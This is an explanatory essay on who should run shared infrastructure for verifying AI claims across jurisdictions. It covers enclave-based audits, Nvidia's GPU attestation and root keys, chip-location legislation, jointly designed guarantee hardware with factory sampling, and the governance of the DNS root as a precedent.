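# Who should govern shared technical infrastructure for AI verification across jurisdictions

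## What AI verification shares across borders, and what a steward would control

AI verification means giving one party good grounds to believe another's claim about an AI system without having to take its word. Some of these claims are commercial, such as a company's claim that it deletes its customers' data or that a model passed a safety test before release. Others belong in treaties, such as the claim that a data centre runs finished models but trains no new ones. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, argues that verification would let the US and China pace development together without either side naively trusting the other.

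Most of what follows concerns two kinds of evidence. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An attestation is a signed statement, usually made by hardware, about what software or model a machine is running. The relying party is whoever acts on either kind of evidence, such as a regulator, a customer or another state.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most core internet protocols, outlines attestation in *RFC 9334*. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues compare the process to getting a passport. A citizen takes a birth certificate to the passport office, which checks it and issues a passport. An immigration desk that knows nothing else about the citizen accepts the passport because it trusts the office. In attestation, the machine is the citizen, the checking service is the passport office, and the relying party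 is the immigration desk. The relying party's trust has to start with a trust anchor, the key or certificate that a checker accepts without further proof and from which all other trust derives.

Countries that check each other in this way come to depend on shared message formats, keys, lists and records. A steward is the body that runs one of these on behalf of those who depend on it. Capture means that one state, firm or bloc gains the power to use the steward for its own ends.

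### A developer in country A, a regulator in country B

Suppose a developer in country A sells access to a model and says it is the one that passed an agreed evaluation. A regulator in country B has to decide whether to allow it on B's market. The developer will not hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copied them would have the product. The regulator does not want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could then train the model to answer them.

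*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) comes closest to a worked-out solution. It presents a procedure designed at Cambridge, along with a prototype. The procedure relies on secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

The regulator and an outside auditor agree on the test code and the questions. An enclave then starts up and produces a signed report of the software it is running, along with a new encryption key. The developer and the auditor each compare the report with the software they expected and check the signature against the hardware vendor's public key. Once these checks pass, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall score. It also computes hashes of the model and the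 test, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files. A signed statement linking these hashes to the score goes into a transparency log, which is a public record.

That establishes which model was tested, but the regulator also needs to know that the developer serves the same model to customers. A second enclave therefore fetches the signed statement from the log, loads and hashes the weights, and aborts if the hash does not match. It attaches an attestation to every answer, linking the model, prompt, reply and score. The regulator in B can send a prompt like any other customer, check the signature and look up the log entry, all without seeing the weights.

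### The six functions

At six points this procedure leans on somebody outside the enclave.

The developer's enclave and the regulator's software need a shared protocol that specifies what the enclave measures, how it signs and how the message is formatted. Somebody has to write that protocol, and a captured author could exclude foreign chips by requiring a feature that only domestic firms offer.

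The regulator checks the signature against a trust anchor, which in the Cambridge prototype belongs to Amazon, the vendor of the enclave hardware. Whoever holds the private key behind that anchor can forge an attestation for a model that was never tested, or refuse to vouch for a rival's machines.

Two countries can choose an auditor together, but forty countries need a list of evaluators whose results they all accept, and probably also a list of the software versions they consider sound. Whoever keeps the list of evaluators can exclude a competent laboratory because of the country it comes from.

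Keeping the tests is a separate job from running them, and it is difficult because the tests have to stay secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for the secrecy. A developer who knows the questions can "teach to the test", and a test of what a model understands about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A captured keeper could pass the questions to developers at home, or hide code in a test to try to steal foreign developers' model weights. The enclave offers some protection against hidden code. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a system in which each side may black out parts of its program if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This does not help a regulator check whether a secret test measures what its keeper says it does. For that, Harack, Trager and colleagues,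 in an Oxford-led review, *Verification for International AI Governance*, call for "meta-evaluations", or tests of the tests, but acknowledge that these may never be perfect.

Verification results can also become unreliable after they are issued. Researchers keep finding attacks on enclaves, and a serious one puts every attestation from the affected hardware in doubt until somebody decides which are still valid. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a user who gets a harmful answer can take the attestation to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something, and somebody then has to rule on the complaint. A captured steward could delay revoking a favored firm's compromised keys and leave a rival's appeal unanswered.

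Finally, whoever pays for the machines, the log and the staff gains some control over them. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, the party that launches and pays for the enclave has one privilege the other party lacks, the ability to turn it off. A state or firm that paid for the whole shared body could do much the same by refusing to fund next year's budget.

### Which functions need one answer for the whole world

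The danger a steward poses is roughly proportional to the number of parties that cannot do without it. If every country could keep its own version of all six functions, the capture of one steward would be a minor local problem. But two things, the format of results and the record of revocations, come close to needing a single worldwide version.

Birkholz and colleagues note that in the IETF's passport comparison, a common standard matters more for the result, which travels to many relying parties, than for the raw evidence, which only the checking service has to read. Border guards everywhere need to be able to read a passport, but nobody needs a worldwide standard for birth certificates. Chip makers could therefore keep their own evidence formats, as long as there is an agreed format for the result. Standardizing only the result is a smaller job than writing one protocol for everything,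 and it gives whoever writes the standard less power to abuse.

Revocation is harder to divide among countries. If country B's record lists a signing key as stolen and country C's does not, a dishonest developer can take a forged attestation to C. It would be worse if a log keeper could show different readers different versions of the log, because the people able to spot a false entry might never see it. Each regulator can decide what to do about a compromised key, but all of them need the same record of which keys are compromised. Disputes require less coordination. A and B need one forum that both accept as final, but another pair of countries could use a different one.

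Verification can use more than one trust anchor, since each relying party keeps its own store of anchors and decides what goes in it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that each party can later choose which signature to believe. A regulator in B that distrusts A's chip maker could then rely on another vendor's signature, or require that all of them agree. Adding anchors makes results harder to fake but weakens confidentiality, because the weights and the test now sit inside several kinds of enclave, and breaking any one kind is enough to leak them. Changing the steward does not remove this trade-off.

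Several lists of evaluators can also coexist, and several sets of tests probably should. Harack and colleagues advise states to develop their own evaluation suites and keep at least part of each secret, which makes the tests harder for developers or other states to get around. A and B must agree on one evaluation for the claim that the model "passed" to mean anything, but they don't need C's consent. With many tests in use, a developer may face dozens of overlapping evaluations unless countries accept each other's results. Developers could also look for the most lenient evaluator. The technology doesn't require a single funder.

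Hashes do not need a central registry, unlike internet domain names, which somebody has to hand out so that two sites do not end up with the same one. Any two parties who hash the same file with the same method get the same value. But a compressed copy of the model, or one with a little extra training, has a different hash and so is not recognised as the same model. Schnabl and colleagues deal with compression by doing it inside an enclave, which then attests that the small model came from the large one. Whether the small model is still "the model that passed" is a matter of judgement, and A and B may well judge differently.

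### How much of this works

Three reviews from mid-2025 considered whether verification can work between states that distrust each other. The Oxford-led review, by Harack and colleagues, is the most hopeful. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, and still found that states could verify many kinds of agreement with existing hardware. But they rate rules about what data centres compute, which include the case of A and B, as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, their rating rises only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same five years. Their plan for data centres uses either purpose-built monitoring hardware or enclave features already on some chips, along with a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

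In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached from outside (taps on the network and sensors for things like power use). The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. The human layers could provide some assurance fairly soon, but they judge that the technical ones will likely be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that verification could itself centralise information and power, and suggest guardrails such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They do not address which organisations should carry out the checking.

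The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mostly records how widely experts disagree. Their estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board thought other things could be checked now or soon, including how much computing power a developer uses and whether it follows safety-testing procedures.

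For A and B, whether enclaves are good enough depends largely on whom the regulator suspects. If it suspects only the developer, Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models. If A's government might be helping the developer cheat, they probably are not. The chips may be in A, where A's engineers would have time to take them apart, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that enclaves can keep secrets from every state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), express similar doubts about existing AI chips.

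They raise a second problem that no enclave can fix. An attestation can show that a model took a test and what it scored, but the test may still be poor. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the science of evaluations was in its early stages, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in March, still calls evaluating frontier AI's capacities a difficult problem.

Practice has advanced only a little since those reviews. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried out an enclave evaluation with nothing at stake, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The first trial with real secrets on both sides was announced in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outsiders tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google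 their questions. One tester was the nonprofit AVERI, which used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, so the trial is about as close as anyone has come to a regulator in B examining a developer in A.

It covers only the testing half of the case. *Beyond Training (2026)*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Google's cloud sells enclaves as a product but does not offer customers Gemini running inside one, so customers cannot check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The survey estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement to make this check possible within two or three years by adapting what they already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)*, however, rates attestation of AI workloads for regulators as still needing research and development.

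Cost is no longer the main obstacle. The Cambridge prototype, which ran on ordinary processors, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. But Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their set-up, on an Nvidia H100, at under 5 per cent. Their delays came from legal agreements and code review. In April Harack had written that the 2024 trial's approach could be "applied at scale today", which looks optimistic given what happened in the Google pilot. The pilot's model was small enough for a single H100. The engineers judged it too much work to strip out Google's proprietary code, so AVERI had to accept some software it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, for a Google model running on Google's cloud.

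## Attestation on AI chips and the companies that hold its root keys

If the Google pilot had run on another company's cloud, Google would not have been vouching for itself, but the pilot would still have depended on Nvidia. The model ran on an Nvidia H100, and verifying an H100's identity requires a key that Nvidia put in the chip and certificates that Nvidia signed.

Birkholz and colleagues call the service that checks a machine's evidence the verifier. It relies on an endorser, who vouches that the machine's signing key is genuine and well protected, and a reference value provider, who supplies the measurements that an untampered machine should produce. The manufacturer typically fills both roles, as Nvidia does for its chips.

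### How an H100 proves what it is

Nvidia has published few details of its attestation procedure. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, talks and experiments on the only open-source part of the system.

Attestation begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises this step can forge evidence later. If a maker generates the keys on factory computers and copies them onto the chips, those computers have held every key. If each chip generates its own, the maker still has to certify the right public keys and no others. Nvidia says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that software, firmware and the host machine can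 never read the key on its newer Blackwell chips. That may well be true, but a foreign regulator cannot check what happened on the production line.

When the GPU starts, it first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code loads the firmware and rejects any that Nvidia has not signed. The chip then measures its security settings and derives a new key pair from the result. It uses the burned-in key to sign a certificate for the new pair, whose private key will sign the attestation report.

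The verifier runs inside an enclave on the server's main processor. It collects a chain of five certificates, running from the report-signing key through the individual GPU, Nvidia's provisioning authority and the chip model up to Nvidia's root. The root certificate is the trust anchor. A tampered driver could supply a false one, so the verifier discards the copy it receives and uses one it already has. It checks every signature in the chain and queries an Nvidia server to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

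The verifier then requests the report, sending a fresh random number for the GPU to include so that nobody can replay an old report. The report contains 64 measurements, mostly hashes of firmware and settings. The verifier checks the report's signature, downloads Nvidia's known good values for that version of the firmware and driver, checks Nvidia's signature on those values, and compares them with the measurements. The GPU fails if there is even one mismatch. If everything matches, the owner can send in secrets such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

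None of these measurements covers the AI model, so software in an enclave on the main processor has to hash it, as in the Cambridge prototype. Intel or AMD vouches for that enclave. A regulator in B who accepts an attestation about a model on an H100 therefore trusts two chip makers, Nvidia and either Intel or AMD.

The technique now works for models much larger than the one in the pilot. Blackwell systems can protect up to eight GPUs working together. In Nvidia's tests on a 397-billion-parameter model, turning on the protection reduced throughput by between 1 and 7.5 per cent. With a slowdown this small, many companies may turn it on for ordinary commercial reasons, and each one that does will rely on the same root certificate.

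### Where the chip maker has the last word

| What the verifier relies on | Who controls it for an Nvidia GPU | What a captured controller could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the signing key sits in a real chip | Nvidia's root certificate authority | Certify a key outside any chip, so that ordinary software passes for a GPU |
| News of stolen keys | Nvidia's certificate status service | Fail a rival's sound chips, or keep passing chips whose keys a friend has stolen |
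| Known good values | Nvidia's reference value service | List altered firmware as good, or delist the version a rival runs |
| The firmware itself | Nvidia's firmware-signing key | Add a hidden function and approve it |

A refusal of service would be noticed at once because chips would start failing their checks, but a false certificate could go unnoticed for years because the verifier can't tell a key that Nvidia has wrongly certified from a key inside a chip.

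A verifier run by another company can still depend on Nvidia. Intel's verification service checks Intel's processors itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia (Intel, 2026). If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no attestation. Intel also offers a local verifier that compares the evidence with known good values without calling Nvidia's attestation service, but it still gets those values and the certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia describes its collection of known good values as a "single, authoritative source".

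A country that Nvidia cut off could keep verifying its GPUs for a while with stored copies of the known good values. In a sample result published by Intel, the GPU's certificate is valid until the last day of 9999, while the certificates for the known good values expire in late 2027. Until then, the country could still validate the stored values, but it would not learn about new firmware or stolen keys.

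Nvidia says it collects IP addresses and the GPUs' unique identities during these checks, and deletes them once it no longer needs them to run, secure and debug the service. An IP address usually shows a rough location, so a government that verifies chips this way gives an American company a partial record of which chips it checks and where.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to rely less on the endorser. A verifier can inspect particular devices and store their public keys, instead of accepting every device the maker vouches for. If inspectors from B did this in a data centre in A, Nvidia could not later add a nonexistent chip to the list. But the inspectors would still depend on Nvidia for the firmware and the known good values, and they would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy of the chips' private keys.

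Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, so the US government could in principle order any of them to use these powers, perhaps in secret. No such order is publicly known. Some of the keys are also held in the US, since Nvidia keeps the second-level certificate authority for at least its network switches at its California headquarters.

How much it matters that Nvidia holds the root keys depends on who is checking whom. If a Chinese regulator wants to verify a claim by an American developer, it has to worry about forgery, because Nvidia's signature offers little protection if the US government wants to help the developer cheat. If an American regulator is checking a Chinese developer that uses Nvidia chips, Washington has little reason to fear a forged certificate, but Beijing has to worry that Nvidia will fail sound chips or collect data on where they are. With Chinese-made chips, the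 same risks would remain, but the two countries' positions would be reversed.

Outsiders can't easily settle such worries by studying the hardware. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two small processors inside the H100 produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents point to one and a company presentation points to the other. Current hardware also has known security weaknesses, including some that Gu and colleagues found and reported to Nvidia.

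### Location checks and the H20

The United States and China are already arguing about what Nvidia's chips might do for the US government. The American argument starts with smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs in about eight months.

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced AI chips are. Its strictest option is to ping the chip. Usually, a server at a known location would send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying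 the reply, but can't make it look closer. The signature has to come from a key inside the chip, so anyone able to forge Nvidia's attestations could also forge locations.

A location check can also be used to disable chips remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could be made to run only if they can verify that they are near trusted landmarks. The Chip Security Act would require only location verification, and it leaves room for much weaker methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, reviews the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including "periodic" on-site audits, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement.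 Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

China reacted within three months of the bill's introduction. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Within weeks, Chinese authorities urged domestic companies to avoid the H20.

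Since then the American proposal has moved forward and Nvidia's position has become less clear. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster said that Nvidia's people responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in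 the annual defence act.

Foster described what Nvidia could add to its chips, which is not evidence that the H20 contained anything hidden. But Nvidia has no good way to prove that it did not. Attestation cannot reassure a buyer who suspects Nvidia, because a passing report shows only that the chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved. The proposal alone gave the Chinese regulator a public reason for distrust, long before any vote.

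### Designs that rivals could trust

Petrie and colleagues propose a different kind of hardware, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors everything that goes in or out. It can sign statements such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing" without revealing the exact amount. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If somebody tries to open it, the device wipes its keys, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor might block the AI chip unless the owner installs a signed update every few months, which would let whoever signs the updates disable the chip by withholding them.

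This moves trust from Nvidia to whoever designs and builds the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states might come to trust such hardware.

The cheapest approach is to start from an open design. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Caliptra is a similar design for building into larger data-centre chips. Anyone can inspect both for flaws, which nobody outside Nvidia can do with most of the H100. Aarne and Petrie think such projects could avoid many weaknesses of commercial security features, whose designers work in a hurry and plan for less determined attackers than a state. These projects usually have little money, but governments could easily fund them. However, an open design doesn't change who holds the keys. If Nvidia built Caliptra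 into a GPU and certified the result under its own root, every row of the table above would still apply, unless somebody else also took over the certificates and the known good values.

Reviewers may also miss a deliberate flaw when they read a finished design, as many cryptographers suspect happened with some encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states design the sensitive parts together and justify each choice in detail. An engineer who wants to plant a weakness then has to give the other side's engineers a good reason for choosing it over the alternatives. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less mature science and has no equivalent to the methods, including mathematical proofs, that let engineers check a processor's logic and firmware fairly well after the fact.

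A joint design would be slow to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, a related feature, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. There is no obvious reason why a design that needs two rival governments to agree would be quicker. The review also argues for seals that show tampering, which are easier to achieve than seals that prevent it. Nuclear inspectors rely on such seals, and a treaty on AI chips could do the same if inspectors regularly visited the chips.

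If two blocs cannot work together even on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All traffic would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without the same backdoor in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed that the blocs were not colluding, which seems a fairly safe assumption for the US and China. Aarne and Petrie mention the cost of security rising from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price, but only as an illustration.

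The part that compares the outputs has to be trustworthy too, so they suggest nesting several enclosures around it, each from a different bloc. They leave the electronics for others to work out, and some of it looks awkward. For example, two processors with different private keys will sign the same statement differently, so the comparison would presumably have to cover the unsigned statement, with each bloc adding its signature afterwards.

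The bigger drawback is that a matching rule prevents forgery by making refusal easy. Either bloc could lock the other's devices by building a processor that gives a wrong answer on some secret signal. Aarne and Petrie identify this danger in a similar proposal, in which each bloc builds the protection for the other's chips. They think it could work for enclosures, since each side would want to build one that the other can't open, but they reject it for guarantee processors because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Two matching processors seem open to the same abuse. Still, the victim would notice a locked chip and could retaliate or leave the agreement. For a treaty between rivals, that is probably better than an undetected forgery, though it may not be for a hospital or power company that runs on such chips.

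### Checking what comes out of the factory

A trusted design is of little use if the factory builds something else, so Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the member states or both oversee production. Some factory machines could be locked to the agreed design, so that changing it would require the body's approval. One person from each major bloc would be on site at all times, and somebody other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. The body would assign chips to test sites and customers at random, so that a saboteur could not send a bad batch to a friendly tester or buy it afterwards.

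Inspectors would also test a small random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, much more thoroughly, including with detailed imaging of the chip. If a saboteur has compromised n devices and inspectors sample each device with probability p, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 compromised devices and a sampling rate of one in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote labels 1 − (1 − p)^n as the chance of catching none, but they use it correctly.)

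That leaves the saboteur with better than a one-in-three chance of success. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the sabotage, inspectors would have to sample almost three devices in every 1,000. If they sampled only one in 1,000, they would reach 95 per cent only if the saboteur had compromised at least 2,995 devices. As a rule of thumb, the sample must be large enough to contain about three compromised devices on average. At a fixed sampling rate, the total number of chips the factory makes does not affect the odds, but a higher total makes inspection more expensive.

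| Compromised devices | Chance of catching one when sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 95% | 0.1% |

Sampling works well against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because the state would need a great many compromised chips. It hardly works against the theft of a powerful model's weights. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to extract them, and no affordable sample will find one device.

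The formula also assumes that the tests detect every bad device in the sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten of them, the effective sampling rate for a backdoor that only imaging could reveal would be one in 10,000, and the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 backdoored chips would fall from 63 to under 10 per cent. The sample must also be random, so the member states would need to agree on who generates the random numbers.

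Factory oversight doesn't help with chips already in data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of them and hope that owners could send some back for refitting. Another approach is to check these chips from the outside, without relying on their own attestations. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that copies the network traffic and repeats some of the computation elsewhere to see whether the results agree. This doesn't rely on Nvidia's root key, but someone has to supply the network taps and the machines that repeat the computation. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

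## How the DNS root is run and how the United States ended its contract

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as rte.ie into the numerical addresses that computers use. Almost everyone online depends on its root, over which the US government long had the final say. The government gave up that authority in 2016, and the system kept working. That makes the DNS root an obvious precedent for a steward of AI verification that no single state controls, although running the root is much easier than overseeing AI verification would be.

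### Why there is one root

When somebody in Brazil opens rte.ie, the Irish broadcaster's site, a computer called a resolver has to find it. The resolver usually belongs to the person's internet provider. If it has no stored addresses to work from, it queries a root server to find the name servers for .ie, which then direct it to the broadcaster's own name servers. The resolver stores the addresses of the .ie name servers for up to two days, so most lookups never reach the root.

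The root servers take their answers from a file called the root zone. It lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ie, along with its name servers. It contains nothing about individual websites, and anyone can download it.

Nobody has to use this root file. Anyone can run an alternative root with their own list of top-level domains and some servers, and hobbyists and companies have run several since the 1990s. But two roots can conflict. In 2001 ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the DNS, added .biz to the main root, although an alternative root already had a .biz with its own customers. The same address could then lead to two different sites, depending on the reader's provider. Site owners want everyone to be able to reach them, so nearly all of them register in the root that nearly all resolvers use. A rival could easily copy the root file, but it would still have to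 persuade each resolver operator to switch.

### How Ireland changed its operator

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a nonprofit affiliate of ICANN, keeps the records of the root zone. Engineers call this job the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, and PTI still publishes under the name IANA. Each country's domain has a manager on record, and replacing that manager requires an application to PTI.

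IANA's *Report on the Transfer of the .IE (Ireland) top-level domain* (2026) describes how it took a quarter of a century to update the record of who manages .ie. University College Dublin had managed the domain since 1988. In 2000 it passed the daily work to a company, IE Domain Registry, but remained the manager on record. The company applied to become the recorded manager in February 2011. The university agreed, but the communications regulator and the responsible government department did not support the move, and the regulator thought the department should hold the domain. IANA staff closed the application that May. The domain kept working as before, and the record stayed out of date for another 15 years.

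The company applied again on 26 April 2026. IANA's *Delegating or transferring a country-code top-level domain (ccTLD)* normally requires the two-letter code to appear in ISO 3166-1, an international standard, so PTI does not have to decide what counts as a country. The new manager must be competent and normally based in the country, the old one must consent, and local internet users must support the change. The guide also requires a statement of support or non-objection from the government. IANA's *Common Questions on delegating and transferring country-code top-level domains (ccTLDs)* expects applicants only to consult the government, not to obtain its consent. Ireland's experience in 2011 suggests that an application without the government's support is unlikely to succeed.

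This time the minister, two domain name companies and the operator of an Irish internet exchange wrote in support, and nobody objected. PTI published its assessment in June. ICANN's board still had to vote, although ICANN (2024) describes its role as a procedural review. The board approved the transfer in July (Murphy, 2026, *Ireland's .ie formally changes hands*), less than three months after the application.

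The company kept its existing servers, so the root zone itself probably did not need to change. If a new manager brings its own name servers, PTI tests them, asks the domain's listed contacts to confirm the request, reviews it and tests the servers again. It then sends the new data to Verisign, the American company that also runs .com.

ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016) governs what Verisign does next. Verisign may run technical checks of its own, but if it finds a problem, ICANN decides whether to go ahead. Verisign then edits the root zone, signs it cryptographically and posts it on a distribution server. It must publish a new root zone file at least every 24 hours and process 99 per cent of routine changes within 72 hours.

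Twelve organisations copy the file from there and publish it through the root servers. The root servers have 13 addresses, because Verisign runs two, and by mid-2023 more than 1,700 machines around the world were answering queries sent to those addresses. Within about two days of publication, the resolver in Brazil will have replaced its cached records of the old .ie name servers with records of the new ones.

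### Who can stop whom

ICANN's members and board make policy, PTI keeps the record, Verisign edits the file and the root server operators publish it. To see how much protection this division gives, suppose an insider wanted to remove .ie from the internet.

PTI could tell Verisign to delete .ie from the root zone. Verisign might question the order, but its contract requires it to make any change that ICANN confirms, so its review guards against clerical errors more than bad decisions. Publicity restrains PTI more. PTI posts requests to transfer a domain while they are pending and publishes its reasons afterwards, and anyone who compared the root zone files from before and after the deletion would see that .ie was missing.

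Verisign is also technically able to delete .ie without asking anyone, though the contract forbids it. Verisign holds the key that signs the file each day. Resolvers that check signatures accept this key because ICANN has signed it with a master key, which ICANN uses only at formal ceremonies. ICANN does not sign the daily file, so these resolvers would accept a false one until ICANN's signature on Verisign's key expired.

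The root server operators could then refuse to publish the false file. Their committee, RSSAC (2019), argues that they must stay independent of each other and of any government or overarching body, so that nobody can capture the system. For many years, most operators worked as volunteers without written agreements. The University of Southern California, which runs one of the servers, recognises IANA as the authoritative source of the root zone, but USC/ISI's *B-Root Statement of Operational Principles* describes accepted practice and disclaims any binding commitment.

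But the operators could not hold out for long, because the signatures in the last good file expire after about two weeks, and resolvers that check them would then reject it. CircleID's *ICANN Gets the Root Zone Too*, posted before the root was signed, predicted that whoever held the keys would win any fight for control, because the other side would have to publish competing keys and persuade people to use them. Signing, which began in 2010, protects users against tampering in transit, but it also moved power from the twelve operators to the two organisations that hold keys.

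A plan to formalize the operators' relations is now under discussion. *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables* (Verd, 2026) reports that the working group that drafted the plan approved it by consensus in February 2026. Formal rules would make it easier to deal with an operator that performed badly. They would also create the kind of overarching body that the operators' committee had warned about, so it matters a great deal what that body could order the operators to do.

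Policy and record keeping are also hard to separate. When Libya asked to transfer .ly in 2025, the manager on record could not consent because the government had dissolved it in 2010. The country also had two rival governments. IANA's *Report on the Transfer of the .LY (Libya) top-level domain* (2025) noted that the United Nations recognised the government supporting the request and not its rival, and it treated the application as uncontested. This was a sensible way to avoid taking sides, but IANA, as record keeper, still had to decide whose support counted.

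A working group of national domain operators found that IANA had sometimes treated a manager's failure to answer an email as consent to the transfer of a domain, even when the manager had already opposed it. In June 2023 IANA staff told the council of the ccNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for national domains, that they would have to act as temporary caretaker in an extraordinary situation that no specific policy covered.

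### Jon Postel and the American contract

For almost thirty years, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the lists of names and numbers for the ARPANET, the US military's research network, and then for the internet. He also chose the first managers of the national domains. The US government paid for the work, but his authority came mainly from the engineers who trusted him.

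A company called Network Solutions, rather than Postel, edited the root zone under a government contract. From 1995 it could also charge people $50 a year for a domain name. Many engineers resented its monopoly and wanted Postel to create competing top-level domains, but it was unclear whether he or the company had the authority to do so.

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed eight of the twelve root server operators and asked them to copy the root zone from his server instead of Network Solutions'. All eight did. The other four, including those running the US government's servers, stayed with Network Solutions. Users noticed nothing, because the data had not changed. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, demanded that Postel reverse the switch and, by one account, told him he would never work on the internet again. Postel switched the operators back and said the change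 had been a test.

Postel, who died that October, split control of the root with one email. He could do this because the operators were free to choose whose file they copied. The split didn't last, because he and his university depended on the US government.

The Commerce Department was already planning to hand the DNS to a private nonprofit, and ICANN was founded that autumn. It took over Postel's functions in 1999 and signed a contract for them with the department in 2000. Verisign bought Network Solutions the same year and took over its job of editing the root zone. The department had hoped to withdraw by 2000, but it stayed until 2016. Until then, ICANN sent every proposed change to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, which had to approve it before Verisign could make the change.

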